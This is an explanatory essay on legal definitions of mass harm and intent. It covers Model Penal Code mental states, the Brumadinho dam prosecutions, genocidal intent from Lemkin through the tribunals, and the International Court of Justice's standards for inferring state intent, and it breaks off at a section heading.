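# Whether Catastrophic Mass Harm Must Be Defined by Intent

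## What does it mean to define a harm by intent?

Lawyers and legislators define mass harm in two ways. An intent-based definition covers an event only if someone had a particular state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. Genocide is the best-known example, since it requires an intent to destroy a group. Under a result-based definition, only the size and cause of the harm matter. Some recent statutes on artificial intelligence mix the two. A massacre counts under both definitions, but when many people die and nobody wanted them to, the choice of definition can determine whether anyone goes to prison, or even whether the event counts as a catastrophe.

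### Five states of mind

Suppose a dam fails at night and the water kills 300 people in the valley below. The versions of this case that follow differ only in what the man who operates the dam was thinking.

In the United States, the usual vocabulary for those thoughts comes from the *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for state legislatures. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted it in 1962 and later reissued it with explanatory notes. It has no legal force until a state enacts it, but the foreword lists thirty-four state codes, enacted between 1962 and 1983, that drew on it to some degree. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose rules on mental elements show its influence. The Code's rules on mental elements start from section 2.02.

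In the worst version, the operator opens the gates because he wants the villagers dead. He acts with purpose because their deaths are his "conscious object". If they die, he has killed them purposely, even if he thought the plan was unlikely to work.

In another version, he opens the gates to save his turbines and realises the water will reach the village before anyone can leave. He would be glad if everyone survived, but he still acts with knowledge because he is aware that deaths are "practically certain" to follow.

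The dam might instead fail by itself, after an engineer has warned the operator that the wall may give way this year and he has kept the reservoir full because lowering it would cost money. The operator is then reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Every full reservoir carries some risk, so being aware of it is not enough to make him reckless. The test also considers the purpose of his conduct, and requires that he departed grossly from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in his place.

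If nobody warned the operator but water had been seeping through the wall for months, he is negligent for not recognizing the risk, because any competent operator would have. Here too the Code requires a "gross deviation", this time from reasonable care, so the ordinary carelessness that can support a civil lawsuit may not be a crime.

Finally, suppose he did everything right and an earthquake larger than any geologist had predicted broke the wall. He can be held responsible for the deaths only under strict liability, which the Code calls absolute liability. It applies regardless of what he meant, knew or could have known. The American Law Institute confined it to "violations", minor offences that carry a fine or another civil penalty and do not count as crimes.

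The same 300 deaths therefore lead to very different sentences. The terms below are the Code's ordinary maximums for each offence.

| What was in the operator's mind | Mental element | Offence | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wanted the deaths | Purpose | Murder | Life |
| He was practically certain of them | Knowledge | Murder | Life |
| He saw the risk and took it | Recklessness | Manslaughter | Ten years |
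| He missed a risk he should have seen | Negligence | Negligent homicide | Five years |
| He was blameless | None | No homicide | None |

One important exception is that a reckless killing counts as murder if the recklessness shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life." The Code also includes the death penalty for murder as a bracketed option, and the institute took no position on whether states should keep it.

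In a real case, the hardest question is usually whether someone was reckless or merely negligent, because the answer depends on whether he actually took in a warning. An operator who leaves an inspection report unopened may still be liable. Where an offence requires knowledge of a fact, such as a crack in the wall, it is enough that he was aware of a high probability of the crack, unless he actually believed it was not there. Prosecutors also get some help from the rule that proof of purpose satisfies any requirement of knowledge, recklessness or negligence. A defendant therefore cannot defeat a manslaughter charge by showing that he killed on purpose.

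The Code also requires at least recklessness when a criminal statute does not specify a mental element. A law that simply makes it a crime to cause 300 deaths would therefore still require proof that the defendant was at least reckless. A legislature that wants to define the crime by result alone must make clear that it intends strict liability, and a conviction on that basis then counts only as a violation.

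The death toll of 300 has barely mattered so far, because the Code defines homicide as causing the death of "another human being". The flood is therefore 300 homicides, with no higher grade for the total. Scale does have a limited role. Under the death-penalty provisions, knowingly endangering many people counts against a murderer. And if a reckless operator foresaw one farmer drowning but the water killed a whole village, he is responsible for the villagers' deaths only if they are the same kind of harm as the one he foresaw and are not too remote or accidental to bear on his guilt.

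### Motive, specific intent and dolus eventualis

Motive is the reason behind an aim. If one operator drowns the village out of hatred and another does it to inherit the land, both commit murder because both have the purpose of killing. Under the American Law Institute's scheme, their motives matter at sentencing, if at all. When a court considers a death sentence, killing for money is an aggravating circumstance, and a killer's belief that he had a moral justification is a mitigating one.

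A legislature can, however, make a motive part of the crime. The Code's arson section covers a person who causes an explosion to destroy property, even his own, in order to collect the insurance. If an owner blows up his dam for the insurance money, the prosecutor must prove that motive, which has become a specific intent, meaning an aim beyond the act itself. Burglary likewise requires entering a building with the purpose of committing a crime inside. In the dam case, ordinary intent is the aim of killing the villagers. The specific intent that genocide requires would be the further aim of destroying the group they belong to by killing them.

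American common law sorted most crimes into those of "general intent" and those of "specific intent", and *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020) endorses the long-standing complaint that both terms are vague and confusing. The drafters of the Model Penal Code dropped them. As the treatise chapter *§ 12.04 Model Penal Code* explains, they instead attached a state of mind to each element of an offence, so that a court can ask separately what a burglar knew about the building and what he planned to do there.

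Even the word "intent" is ambiguous. In the definitions section of UMKC's *Model Penal Code*, a law school's copy of selected provisions, "intentionally" means only purposely. Many people would say that the operator who knowingly drowned a village to save his turbines killed on purpose. Under the Code he did not kill purposely, though he is still a murderer. If a definition of mass harm requires "intent" without explaining the word, people can dispute whether his act counts.

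Many civil-law countries, including Brazil, recognise a weaker form of intent called dolus eventualis, which covers a person who foresees a result as possible and accepts it without wanting it. The Code has no such category and would usually treat that person as reckless, so the same state of mind can count as intent in one legal system but not in another.

A dam failure almost as large as the one imagined here is now before the Brazilian courts. On 25 January 2019 a dam holding waste from a Vale mine collapsed at Brumadinho, in the state of Minas Gerais, and killed 272 people, including two unborn babies. Four months earlier a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had certified the dam as stable despite documented signs of serious structural risk, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), a statement by ECCHR, a human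 rights organisation in Berlin. Employees of both companies face 272 counts of homicide. If *Federal Court Opens Hearings in Brumadinho Dam Collapse Case*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, is right, the prosecutors rely on dolus eventualis and allege a conscious disregard of the risk, so they don't need to claim that anyone wanted the deaths. The defence calls the rupture unforeseeable, according to the same report. TÜV SÜD maintains that its declarations were legitimate and that the dam was stable when it issued them.

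A large company raises the separate problem of whose state of mind counts. In March 2024 a federal appeals court dismissed the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, because it found no evidence of his involvement. The Superior Court of Justice reversed that decision on 7 April 2026 and let the case resume (Agência Brasil, 2026).

### What a definition is for

People can use a definition of mass harm to label an event, justify punishing someone, trigger duties to prevent or report harm, or allocate compensation. They often argue about whether intent should matter without saying which of these uses they have in mind.

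The case for considering intent is strongest in punishment. A criminal conviction condemns a person, and if results alone set the sentence, the operator who murdered the people in the valley would serve the same time as the one surprised by the earthquake. The American Law Institute gives this as its reason for limiting strict liability to fines, since a fine for a violation does not carry the condemnation of a crime. Deterrence is another reason to consider the offender's state of mind, because the threat of prison cannot do much to change the conduct of someone who could not have seen the danger. But neither argument shows that punishment should require purpose. The Code punishes negligent homicide, where the offender never noticed the risk, and its explanatory notes defend penal sanctions for some inadvertent killings. People still disagree about how low a level of culpability should justify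 prison.

Duties to prevent and report must apply before anyone dies. A regulator who orders inspections wants them at every large dam, and most dams have operators who mean well. If the duty to report seepage applied only to people who intended a flood, it would miss nearly all the seepage. Intent still has a small role in choosing precautions, because guards help prevent sabotage but a weak wall needs engineers. Intent also matters when a prosecutor wants to punish someone for breaking the duty, but the question then is whether he knew he was failing to inspect, not whether he wanted anyone to die.

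The mental element matters even less for compensation. A widow's loss does not depend on what the operator was thinking, although some courts award extra damages against a defendant who acted with malice. After the Brumadinho dam collapse, compensation progressed much faster than punishment. Costa (2026) reported in *Brumadinho tragedy case heads to court after seven years* that nobody had been held criminally responsible more than seven years after the collapse, and that the court had scheduled hearings until May 2027. Yet Vale says it had carried out 81 percent of its reparation agreement by December 2025. That figure measures money spent, which may not be how the families would measure repair. A civil claim against TÜV SÜD has been before a court in Munich since 2019, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) by Pogust Goodhead,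 a law firm involved in the case.

The same separation held after an acquittal. After a dam owned by the mining company Samarco collapsed in 2015, also in Minas Gerais, a criminal court cleared Samarco, its owners Vale and BHP, and Samarco's president at the time. Prosecutors said they would appeal. The Canadian Mining Journal's *Brazilian court clears BHP, Vale, and Samarco of charges* notes that the defendants faced separate civil claims for environmental damage, and BHP said it remained committed to the compensation effort.

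Whether intent belongs in a label depends on whether the speaker wants to describe the event or to blame someone for it. People can count the dead or call an event a "disaster" without judging anyone's state of mind, but calling it a "massacre" requires such a judgment. An association of Brumadinho families calls the dam collapse a "tragedy-crime", an accusation that no court has yet upheld.

Using one definition for several of these purposes causes problems. If a legislature used its definition of murder to decide which dams need inspection, inspectors would overlook dams that could collapse without anyone intending it.

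### The Model Penal Code's catastrophe offence

Section 220.2 of the Code, "Causing or Risking Catastrophe", shows how a statute can keep the harm and the state of mind apart. Its drafters at the American Law Institute described it as "an innovation in American law". The offence begins with a person who "causes a catastrophe", and the text then lists the means: "explosion, fire, flood, avalanche, collapse of building", followed by the release of poison gas, radioactive material or another "harmful or destructive force or substance". A catch-all brings in "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". Nothing in this description refers to what anyone was thinking. The mental element enters afterwards and sets the grade:

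- Causing a catastrophe purposely or knowingly is a felony of the second degree, with an ordinary maximum of ten years in prison.
- Causing one recklessly is a felony of the third degree, with a maximum of five years.
- Recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe, by fire, explosives or the other listed dangerous means, is a misdemeanor, with a maximum of one year.
- Knowingly or recklessly failing to take reasonable measures to prevent or mitigate a catastrophe is also a misdemeanor, but only for someone who knows that he has a legal duty to act, or who did or agreed to the act that caused the danger.

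The flood in the valley is thus the same catastrophe whether the operator wanted it or gambled that the wall would hold. He can commit the two misdemeanors even if the wall does hold. The penalties seem light compared with those for murder, but this offence does not require a death, and a prosecutor can charge the homicides as well. Section 220.2 has no grade for negligence, so an operator who never understood the seepage commits no offence under it, even though he has caused a catastrophe in the ordinary sense of the word. He can be charged only with negligent homicide.

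The Code also gives no number of deaths at which an accident becomes a catastrophe. Missouri's statute, reproduced in the law firm Combs Waterkotte's *Causing catastrophe*, sets the threshold at death or serious physical injury to ten or more people, or substantial damage to five buildings or to a vital public facility such as a dam. It also requires the offender to act knowingly, so the operator who gambled on the wall would not be guilty of the offence, regardless of how many people died. New Jersey's statute uses "widespread injury or damage" instead of "catastrophe", as shown in Justia's *Causing or risking widespread injury or damage* (2024).

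Pennsylvania's legislature kept the Code's structure but raised the grades for causing and for risking a catastrophe by one step each, so recklessly risking a catastrophe is a felony there (FindLaw, *Causing or risking catastrophe*). In 1985 the state's supreme court upheld the convictions of defendants who had poured large quantities of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. According to the case summary in ELR's *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985), the prosecution had to prove a risk of widespread injury or damage, but not actual harm. The convictions stood even though government action had contained much of the pollution.

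## Why does genocide require an intent to destroy a group?

Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, a person commits genocide by doing one of five listed acts with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The Convention sets no minimum death toll, so someone who kills a few people with that intent can be guilty of genocide, while a ruler responsible for a million deaths without it may not be. Lawyers have argued since the 1940s over how strong the intent must be and who must hold it.

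### From Lemkin to the Convention

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish lawyer of Jewish descent who fled to the United States after Germany invaded Poland, coined the word "genocide" from the Greek *genos*, a race or tribe, and the Latin ending for killing. In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, Lemkin (1944) used it for "a coordinated plan of different actions" against the foundations of a national group's life, with the aim of annihilating the group. The idea included an aim from the start, but killing was only one of the methods. Lemkin described attacks in eight fields, including politics, culture, religion and economic life. The Jews of Warsaw received 20 percent of their pre-war diet, while the German population received 93 percent of theirs. In western Poland, Poles could not marry without permission from a German governor, who refused it as a matter of principle. In Luxembourg, the occupiers stopped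 primary schools from teaching French.

Some of Lemkin's examples are hard to see as parts of a plan to destroy anyone. Greenawalt (1999), in *Rethinking Genocidal Intent*, points to his complaint that German policy made alcohol and pornography cheaper in Poland. The historian Dirk Moses, in *The Holocaust, Genocide, and the Origins of the Commensurability Problem*, attributes the breadth of Lemkin's concept to his political aim of covering both the Jews and the other peoples under Nazi occupation with a single term.

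Prosecutors at Nuremberg sometimes used Lemkin's word "genocide", but the judges left it out of their 1946 judgment. They also confined crimes against humanity to acts committed after the war began in September 1939, so a government that destroyed a minority in peacetime would have escaped punishment. Cuba, Panama and India responded with a draft UN resolution, according to a history of the treaty in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*. The General Assembly adopted *The crime of genocide* (1946), resolution 96(I), without a vote on 11 December. The resolution stated no mental element and condemned the crime whether committed on "religious, racial, political or any other" grounds.

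Over the next two years, the drafters put the aim back and shortened the list of groups.

| Text | Protected groups | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| Lemkin, 1944 | National and ethnic | A plan with the aim of annihilating the group |
| Resolution 96(I), 1946 | Racial, religious, political and other | None stated |
| UN Secretariat draft, 1947 | Racial, national, linguistic, religious, political | The "purpose" of destroying the group or preventing its preservation or development |
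| Ad Hoc Committee draft, 1948 | National, racial, religious, political | Intent to destroy the group "on grounds of" its members' origin, belief or opinion |
| Convention, 1948 | National, ethnical, racial, religious | Intent to destroy the group "as such" |

The most important cut from the draft was the protection of political groups. The Soviet Union and several other states argued that people join and leave such groups at will, and some delegates feared that governments would not ratify a treaty that covered their treatment of political enemies. The final text also omitted the Ad Hoc Committee's separate article on cultural genocide, but its list of acts included a related one, the forced transfer of children.

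Most of the argument about the mental element concerned motive, according to Greenawalt's reading of the minutes. In the Ad Hoc Committee, the Soviet delegate insisted that genocide meant destroying people because of their race, nationality or religion. The American chairman, John Maktos, worried that killers would escape by claiming some other reason, such as economics. The committee sided with the Soviet delegate. In the General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, Venezuela then proposed replacing the list of motives with the words "as such". Its delegate called the list "a powerful weapon in the hands of the guilty". New Zealand's delegate replied that modern bombing might destroy whole groups, and that without a list of motives someone might call such bombing genocide.

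Venezuela's amendment passed by 27 votes to 22, with two abstentions, but its supporters disagreed about what it meant. Brazil's delegate voted for it because he thought the new wording left out motive, while France's voted for it after Venezuela explained that the wording included motive by implication. Prince Wan of Siam pointed out that "as such" could mean either "in that" the victims form a racial or religious group or "because" they do. Uruguay asked for a working group to resolve the ambiguity, but the committee refused. The drafters clearly wanted to keep genocide separate from war and other mass killing, and the Secretariat had warned that a loose definition might expand "indefinitely". But they never settled whether "intent" required purpose or whether knowledge was enough.

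### What Article II requires

Article II of the Convention lists five acts:

- (a) killing members of the group
- (b) causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- (c) "deliberately inflicting" on the group living conditions "calculated to bring about its physical destruction", whether complete or partial
- (d) taking measures meant to stop the group from having children
- (e) forcibly moving the group's children to another group

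Each act requires its own ordinary intent. The default rule in the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court, is that a person intends a result if he means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". This covers what the Model Penal Code calls purpose and knowledge. An artillery officer who shells a house has the ordinary intent for killing if he is certain that the family inside will die, but not if he merely risks their deaths. For paragraph (d), the International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, also requires coercion, so a voluntary birth-control programme falls outside it.

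Paragraph (c) matters most for deaths from hunger, disease and exposure. The final text has "calculated" where the Ad Hoc Committee had written "aimed at causing their deaths". In English legal usage, "calculated" can mean either designed or merely likely, but after "deliberately" it is hard to read as anything weaker than designed. A government that cuts a minority's rations to a fifth in order to starve it falls under the paragraph even before anyone has died, but one that ruins the harvest through a foolish farm policy does not. This is one reason historians argue about what Stalin wanted during the Soviet famine of the early 1930s.

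Genocide requires a specific intent to destroy the group, in addition to the act and its ordinary intent. The destruction need not happen. Ambos (2009), in *What does ‘intent to destroy’ in genocide mean?*, imagines a white racist who wants to destroy the black population of a large city but kills only a few people. His aim and those few killings would satisfy the definition. The International Criminal Court's supplementary rules make such a case harder to establish, because their criteria include "a manifest pattern of similar conduct" around the killings.

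The words "as such" mean that the intent must be to destroy the group, not just its individual members. Suppose that the villagers below the dam all belong to a religious minority. If the operator drowns them to save his turbines, he has murdered them, but without intending to destroy their religious group. If he drowns them because he hates their religion, he has chosen his victims by group, but the International Law Commission's reading requires more. He must intend to destroy the group itself, or at least a substantial part of it. His motive can be almost anything, including greed for the land. Park notes in *Proving Genocidal Intent* that commentators treat hatred of the group as the typical motive, but a killer without it can still have the intent.

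### How the tribunals read the intent

International judges first applied these words to individual defendants in the 1990s, after the UN Security Council created tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. Jean-Paul Akayesu, mayor of the Rwandan commune of Taba, faced charges over the massacre and rape of between 2,000 and 7,000 Tutsi civilians. The Rwanda tribunal convicted him of genocide in September 1998. It required a perpetrator who "clearly seeks to produce the act charged", and Akayesu's public call for the extermination of the Tutsi was evidence that he did.

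But the judges also complained that such an intent is "difficult, even impossible, to determine", and allowed a court to deduce it from the general context, including crimes that other people committed against the same group. Greenawalt objects that if taking part in a genocidal campaign is enough to prove the intent, the requirement matters little in judging the individual. In one sentence, the judges even describe the offender as culpable because he "knew or should have known" that his act would destroy a group, which sounds more like negligence than purpose.

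The case of Goran Jelisić, who executed detainees in the Bosnian town of Brčko, raised the opposite problem of a killer who seemed to have no plan. The Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges acquitted him of genocide in 1999 because he had a disturbed personality and chose his victims at random, which they took to mean that he "killed arbitrarily rather than with the clear intent to destroy a group". According to Ambos, the appeal judges rejected this reasoning in 2001 because a disturbed man can still want to destroy a group, and so can one who kills somewhat at random or hopes to profit from the killing. They did not order a new trial, so the acquittal stood. They also rejected the prosecutor's argument that knowing the likely consequence of his acts was enough for genocide.

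That argument came up again in the case of General Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb commander at Srebrenica, where Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys in 1995. The trial chamber convicted him of genocide in 2001, partly because he was "undeniably" aware of what the killings would do to the community. The appeals chamber overturned that conviction in 2004 because it found that Krstić knew of other men's genocidal intent but did not share it. It convicted him instead of aiding and abetting genocide, which required knowledge of that intent but not the intent itself.

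### Would knowledge be enough?

Greenawalt had argued against this line before the Krstić judgments, mainly because of how it would apply to subordinates. Adolf Eichmann organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, and an Israeli court inferred his intent from the breadth of his work. If he had instead run a single camp and killed whichever prisoners arrived, he would have known that he was helping to destroy a people, but his duties would not have required him to want that. A prosecutor would have had to prove that he personally wanted the Jews destroyed, and Greenawalt doubts that a conviction should depend on this.

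He also worried about campaigns whose official goal was something other than destroying a group. Between 1962 and 1972, as many as half of Paraguay's Northern Aché Indians died in attacks meant to clear their land for development. The country's defence minister conceded that there were victims and victimizers but denied any intent to destroy the Aché. On the strict reading, that denial was a serious legal defence.

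Greenawalt would instead convict someone who commits one of the listed acts in furtherance of a campaign targeting members of a protected group, knowing that the campaign's goal or obvious effect is to destroy the group in whole or in part. He argues that the text allows this because "intent" has often included knowledge, both in common law and in the Rome Statute. To keep the definition from becoming too broad, he requires a very serious threat to the survival of the group or of a clearly defined segment of it. The act must also be criminal by itself, so a lawful war of attrition would not become genocide simply because the generals could foresee the casualties.

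The Akayesu judges had suggested treating the subordinate as an accomplice instead. Greenawalt finds the logic strange. If a general who wants to destroy the group orders a soldier to kill, and the soldier obeys without sharing that aim, the general is guilty of genocide through the soldier's killings. The soldier is then an accomplice to the general's complicity in the soldier's own killings.

The tribunals kept the purpose requirement. In a later Srebrenica case, against Vidoje Blagojević and Dragan Jokić, the trial judges held that even knowing the group's destruction was inevitable would not be enough. Ambos partly agrees with Greenawalt. He argues that foot soldiers cannot destroy a group by themselves and mostly carry out other people's plans, so it should be enough that they know they are part of a genocidal campaign. He does not require them to know that the group will actually be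 destroyed, since a person can only hope for a future event of that kind. He keeps the purpose requirement for leaders and for organisers like Eichmann because he fears that courts would otherwise come to call every persecution genocide.

Awkwardly, under this compromise a camp guard who knew about the campaign would be a full perpetrator, but an administrator who ran the trains purely to advance his career would not, because he didn't share the leaders' aim. National laws also differ. Under Britain's International Criminal Court Act 2001, awareness of a consequence can count as intention for genocide, while the American statute requires a "specific intent to destroy".

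Even Greenawalt's version would leave out most unintended mass harm. The operator who drowns the village to save his turbines knows that its people will die, and he may know that they are the last members of their faith. He is still not guilty of genocide, because nobody targeted them for their faith.

### Must the destruction be physical?

A group can disappear while its members stay alive, for example if a government scatters them and bans their language and religion. The Yugoslavia tribunal decided in the Krstić trial that an intent to destroy a group only in this social sense is not genocidal, because the perpetrator must seek the group's physical or biological destruction. The International Court of Justice took the same view in the cases Bosnia and Croatia brought against Serbia.

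The five acts are the same under either reading, so the dispute is about what the perpetrator must be trying to achieve. In 2018 UN investigators concluded that one aim of the mass sexual violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, was to weaken the "social cohesion" of their community. Rape can be a listed act because it causes serious bodily and mental harm. But if the soldiers wanted to break up the community rather than kill it off, that aim would not count as intent to destroy the group under the physical reading.

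Deen-Racsmány, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”*, argues that the International Court of Justice adopted the criminal tribunals' reading too mechanically. A criminal court has to read an offence strictly, in fairness to the accused, whereas a court deciding whether a state has broken a treaty starts from the ordinary meaning of the text and its purpose. It turns to the drafters' debates mainly when the text is unclear. Article II does not limit "destroy" to physical destruction, and Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen argued for the wider reading in his partial dissent in the Krstić appeal.

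The text gives some support to this view, since the word "physical" appears in paragraph (c) but not in the opening definition, and moving children to another group need not kill anyone. The drafters' decision to drop cultural genocide counts against it, and the courts have relied heavily on that decision. Another objection is that if the definition were read differently for states and individuals, a court could hold a state responsible for a genocide of which no person could be convicted. In Gambia's case against Myanmar over the Rohingya, both sides accepted the physical reading at the January 2026 hearings.

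### The Cambodian verdicts

The Khmer Rouge, Pol Pot's communist movement, killed an estimated 1.5 million people between 1975 and 1979, about a fifth of Cambodia's population. Greenawalt, writing long before the verdicts, doubted the killings would fit a purpose-based definition, because the regime acted in the name of communism. The historian Ben Kiernan thought the treatment of the Cham, a Muslim minority, did fit. He pointed to evidence that the regime singled them out, for example by forcing them to eat pork.

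In November 2018 a tribunal set up by Cambodia and the United Nations found that the Khmer Rouge had committed genocide against the Cham and the country's ethnic Vietnamese. It convicted Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy, of both genocides, and Khieu Samphan, the former head of state, of only the genocide against the Vietnamese. It also convicted both men of crimes against humanity, including murder, extermination and political persecution, for the killing of people from the Khmer majority. The genocide charges did not cover these victims. The regime had killed many of them as class enemies or suspected traitors, and the drafters of the 1948 Genocide Convention had removed political groups from the list of groups it protects.

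Kiernan estimates that about 90,000 Cham and 20,000 Vietnamese died, roughly 7 percent of a total of about 1.67 million deaths. The share who died through genocide must be smaller, because some of the Cham and Vietnamese died of hunger and disease. The tribunal examined only selected places and policies, so its verdicts do not establish how many of the remaining 93 percent of deaths resulted from crimes.

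More than a third of Cambodia's Cham died under the Khmer Rouge, as did nearly all the Vietnamese who had stayed in the country. The Genocide Convention was meant to prevent losses of this kind. But a Khmer schoolteacher whom the regime executed as an enemy of the revolution suffered the same harm, and a reader who knew only about the genocide verdict would miss most of the killing.

### Structures, security and the case for a narrow crime

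Moses (2022) recounts in *Fit for Purpose?* that the scholars who founded genocide studies in the 1980s built the field on Lemkin's book, and that some of them wanted a broader concept than the lawyers had kept. The sociologist Leo Kuper would have found intent wherever a group's destruction was a foreseeable consequence of an act. The Australian historian Tony Barta went further in 1987. Settlers in Australia took land for sheep and cattle, and Aboriginal peoples died of hunger, disease and violence as a result, often without any official plan to destroy them. Barta called the outcome a genocidal society, as distinct from a genocidal state. On his account, historians who search the archives for an order to exterminate will overlook how the destruction happened.

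Mohan (2025), in *Reframing Genocide*, keeps the word "intent" but looks for it in structures. Courts would identify genocide from objective signs of a genocidal structure, without trying to establish what individual perpetrators thought. She argues that the present approach makes denial easy, because a government can always point to uncertainty about those thoughts, and that this has held back prevention.

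Her argument is stronger for prevention than for punishment. A government can decide whether to send peacekeepers without knowing what each militia leader wants, but a judge sending one of those leaders to prison for life needs to know something about him that can't all be inferred from the structure around him. The legal scholar Richard Falk drew a similar distinction during the arguments over Vietnam, after a citizens' tribunal founded by the philosopher Bertrand Russell had accused the United States of genocide. Falk thought the charge implausible as a criminal indictment but suggested that it might hold under a looser standard of political and moral responsibility.

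Moses objects in his 2021 book *The Problems of Genocide* that the word "genocide" draws attention away from other ways of killing civilians. Governments bomb cities, blockade ports and fire on villages. He argues that they do much of this killing in search of complete and lasting safety, which he calls permanent security. Because the public saves its greatest horror for massacres that resemble the Holocaust, civilian deaths in the name of security look like a regrettable part of war.

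Legal findings give Moses's complaint some support. A UN commission on Darfur, the region of Sudan where government forces and militias attacked villages from 2003, declined to find a genocidal policy, partly because it thought the attackers mainly wanted to drive people out to fight an insurgency. But a security motive does not rule out genocide. As Ambos explains, an army that destroys a group as a means of controlling its territory still intends the destruction. If the destruction is only an unwelcome side effect, the army does not intend it in this sense. In 2026 the International Court of Justice rejected Myanmar's counter-insurgency explanation and held it responsible for genocide against the Rohingya. Moses's complaint therefore applies mainly to deaths that a government foresees and accepts but does not need for its aims, and there can be very many of these.

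Defenders of the narrow definition reply that "genocide" would mean little if it covered every famine, bombing campaign and epidemic that killed many people. They add that governments would have less reason to honour their duty to prevent genocide if nearly any large war could trigger it. Greenawalt, who wants a wider definition, finds this argument persuasive where nobody has selected victims by their group.

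Philippe Sands, a law professor who represented Gambia against Myanmar, points out that international law ranks genocide no higher than war crimes or crimes against humanity. This equal rank offers limited comfort to survivors whom the definition of genocide excludes, because "genocide" captured public attention in the 1990s in a way that the other two labels did not. A Khmer survivor whose family's killers were convicted of crimes against humanity may find that far fewer people have heard of the verdict than would have heard of a genocide conviction.

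## How does a court establish the intent of a state?

A criminal tribunal can look for a general's intent in his orders and speeches, and can hear him deny it. Because a state has no mind, a court that asks whether it meant to destroy a group must first decide whose acts count as the state's, and then infer the state's purpose from those acts. The International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, has done this in three genocide judgments. In 2007 and 2015 it did not find that Serbia had committed genocide. On 19 November 2026 it found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had, which was the first time it held a state responsible for committing the crime.

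### Whose acts are the state's?

The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent and punish genocide, but no article expressly forbids them to commit it. When Bosnia sued Serbia over the war of 1992 to 1995, Serbia argued that the treaty did not make states themselves responsible for genocide. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument, reasoning that a treaty that requires a state to stop others from committing genocide must also forbid the state to commit it through its own army. The judges also held that a state can be responsible even if no court has convicted an individual of genocide.

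The conduct of a state's organs, such as its army, police and ministries, counts as the state's own, even if they exceed their orders. The acts of a group outside the state count mainly when the group depends on the state so completely that it is in effect an organ, or when the state directed the particular operation or had effective control of it. Giving a group money and weapons does not by itself make its acts the state's.

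Bosnia's case over Srebrenica failed on this point. The judges accepted that the Bosnian Serb army had committed genocide there and that Serbia had supported it with money and supplies. But they did not find that the army was completely dependent on Serbia or that Serbia had directed the massacre. According to the law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the Court held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent the genocide and failing to cooperate with the Yugoslavia tribunal in punishing it. If the officers who planned the massacre had been organs of Serbia, their intent would have counted as Serbia's.

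Myanmar's case was simpler in this respect. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), most of the killers were the state's own soldiers and police, and nobody disputed that their acts were attributable to the state. The judges could therefore ask what the operations as a whole were meant to achieve, without deciding which commanders were guilty.

### The two tests of proof

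The Court applies two tests to a charge of genocide. The evidence of what happened, for example that soldiers burned a village and shot the people who ran, must be "fully conclusive". If the judges have to infer from a pattern of conduct why the soldiers did it, an intent to destroy the group must be the "only reasonable inference".

In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic considers "fully conclusive" practically the same as the criminal standard of proof, "beyond a reasonable doubt." He thinks the judges avoided that phrase because people associate it with criminal trials.

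The second test began as an answer to Bosnia's lawyers, who argued that Serb forces had committed the same atrocities in so many towns, over such a long time, that the pattern itself showed a plan to destroy the Bosnian Muslims. The judges found this argument too broad. *Intervening to Make an Inference* (2026) recounts that they would accept a pattern as evidence of a plan only if it "could only point to the existence of such intent". They found that Serb forces had killed and abused people on a huge scale elsewhere in Bosnia, but found the specific intent only at Srebrenica.

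Read literally, the 2007 wording would let a state escape responsibility by offering any explanation, however far-fetched. In Croatia v. Serbia, the judges added that the inference must be reasonable, so a rival explanation now has to be reasonable too. The Court still rejected Croatia's claim. It found that Serb forces had killed and seriously injured many Croats in 1991, which were acts of the kinds listed in the Convention, but concluded that the aim had been to drive the Croats out and create an ethnically uniform Serb territory. It also dismissed Serbia's counter-claim over Operation Storm, the 1995 offensive in which Croatia's army retook the Krajina region and most of the Serbs there fled.

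A state accused of genocide can therefore defend itself by arguing that it intended a different atrocity. Myanmar did this earlier in its own case, when it argued that the evidence was consistent with an intent to deport the Rohingya. According to Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026), Myanmar had changed its position by the January 2026 hearings, where it presented the operations as counter-terrorism.

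Critics have long complained that the Court applied the second test too strictly. Some months before the Myanmar judgment, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) said the two tests were designed to make findings of genocide rare. Several states that intervened in the pending cases asked for a less restrictive approach.

The tests do not require the accused state to prove its innocence. Myanmar complained that Gambia was trying to shift the burden of proof by faulting Myanmar for not establishing another explanation. Another article in Just Security's *Proving Genocide* series argues that Myanmar faced only a tactical choice between explaining why the evidence did not support an inference of genocide and staying silent, with a higher risk that the judges would infer genocide.

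These tests also prevent a court from inferring intent in most cases of unintended mass harm. If a dam fails and kills 10,000 members of a minority, carelessness is a reasonable explanation, and one reasonable alternative is enough to rule out an inference of intent.

### The Gambia v. Myanmar

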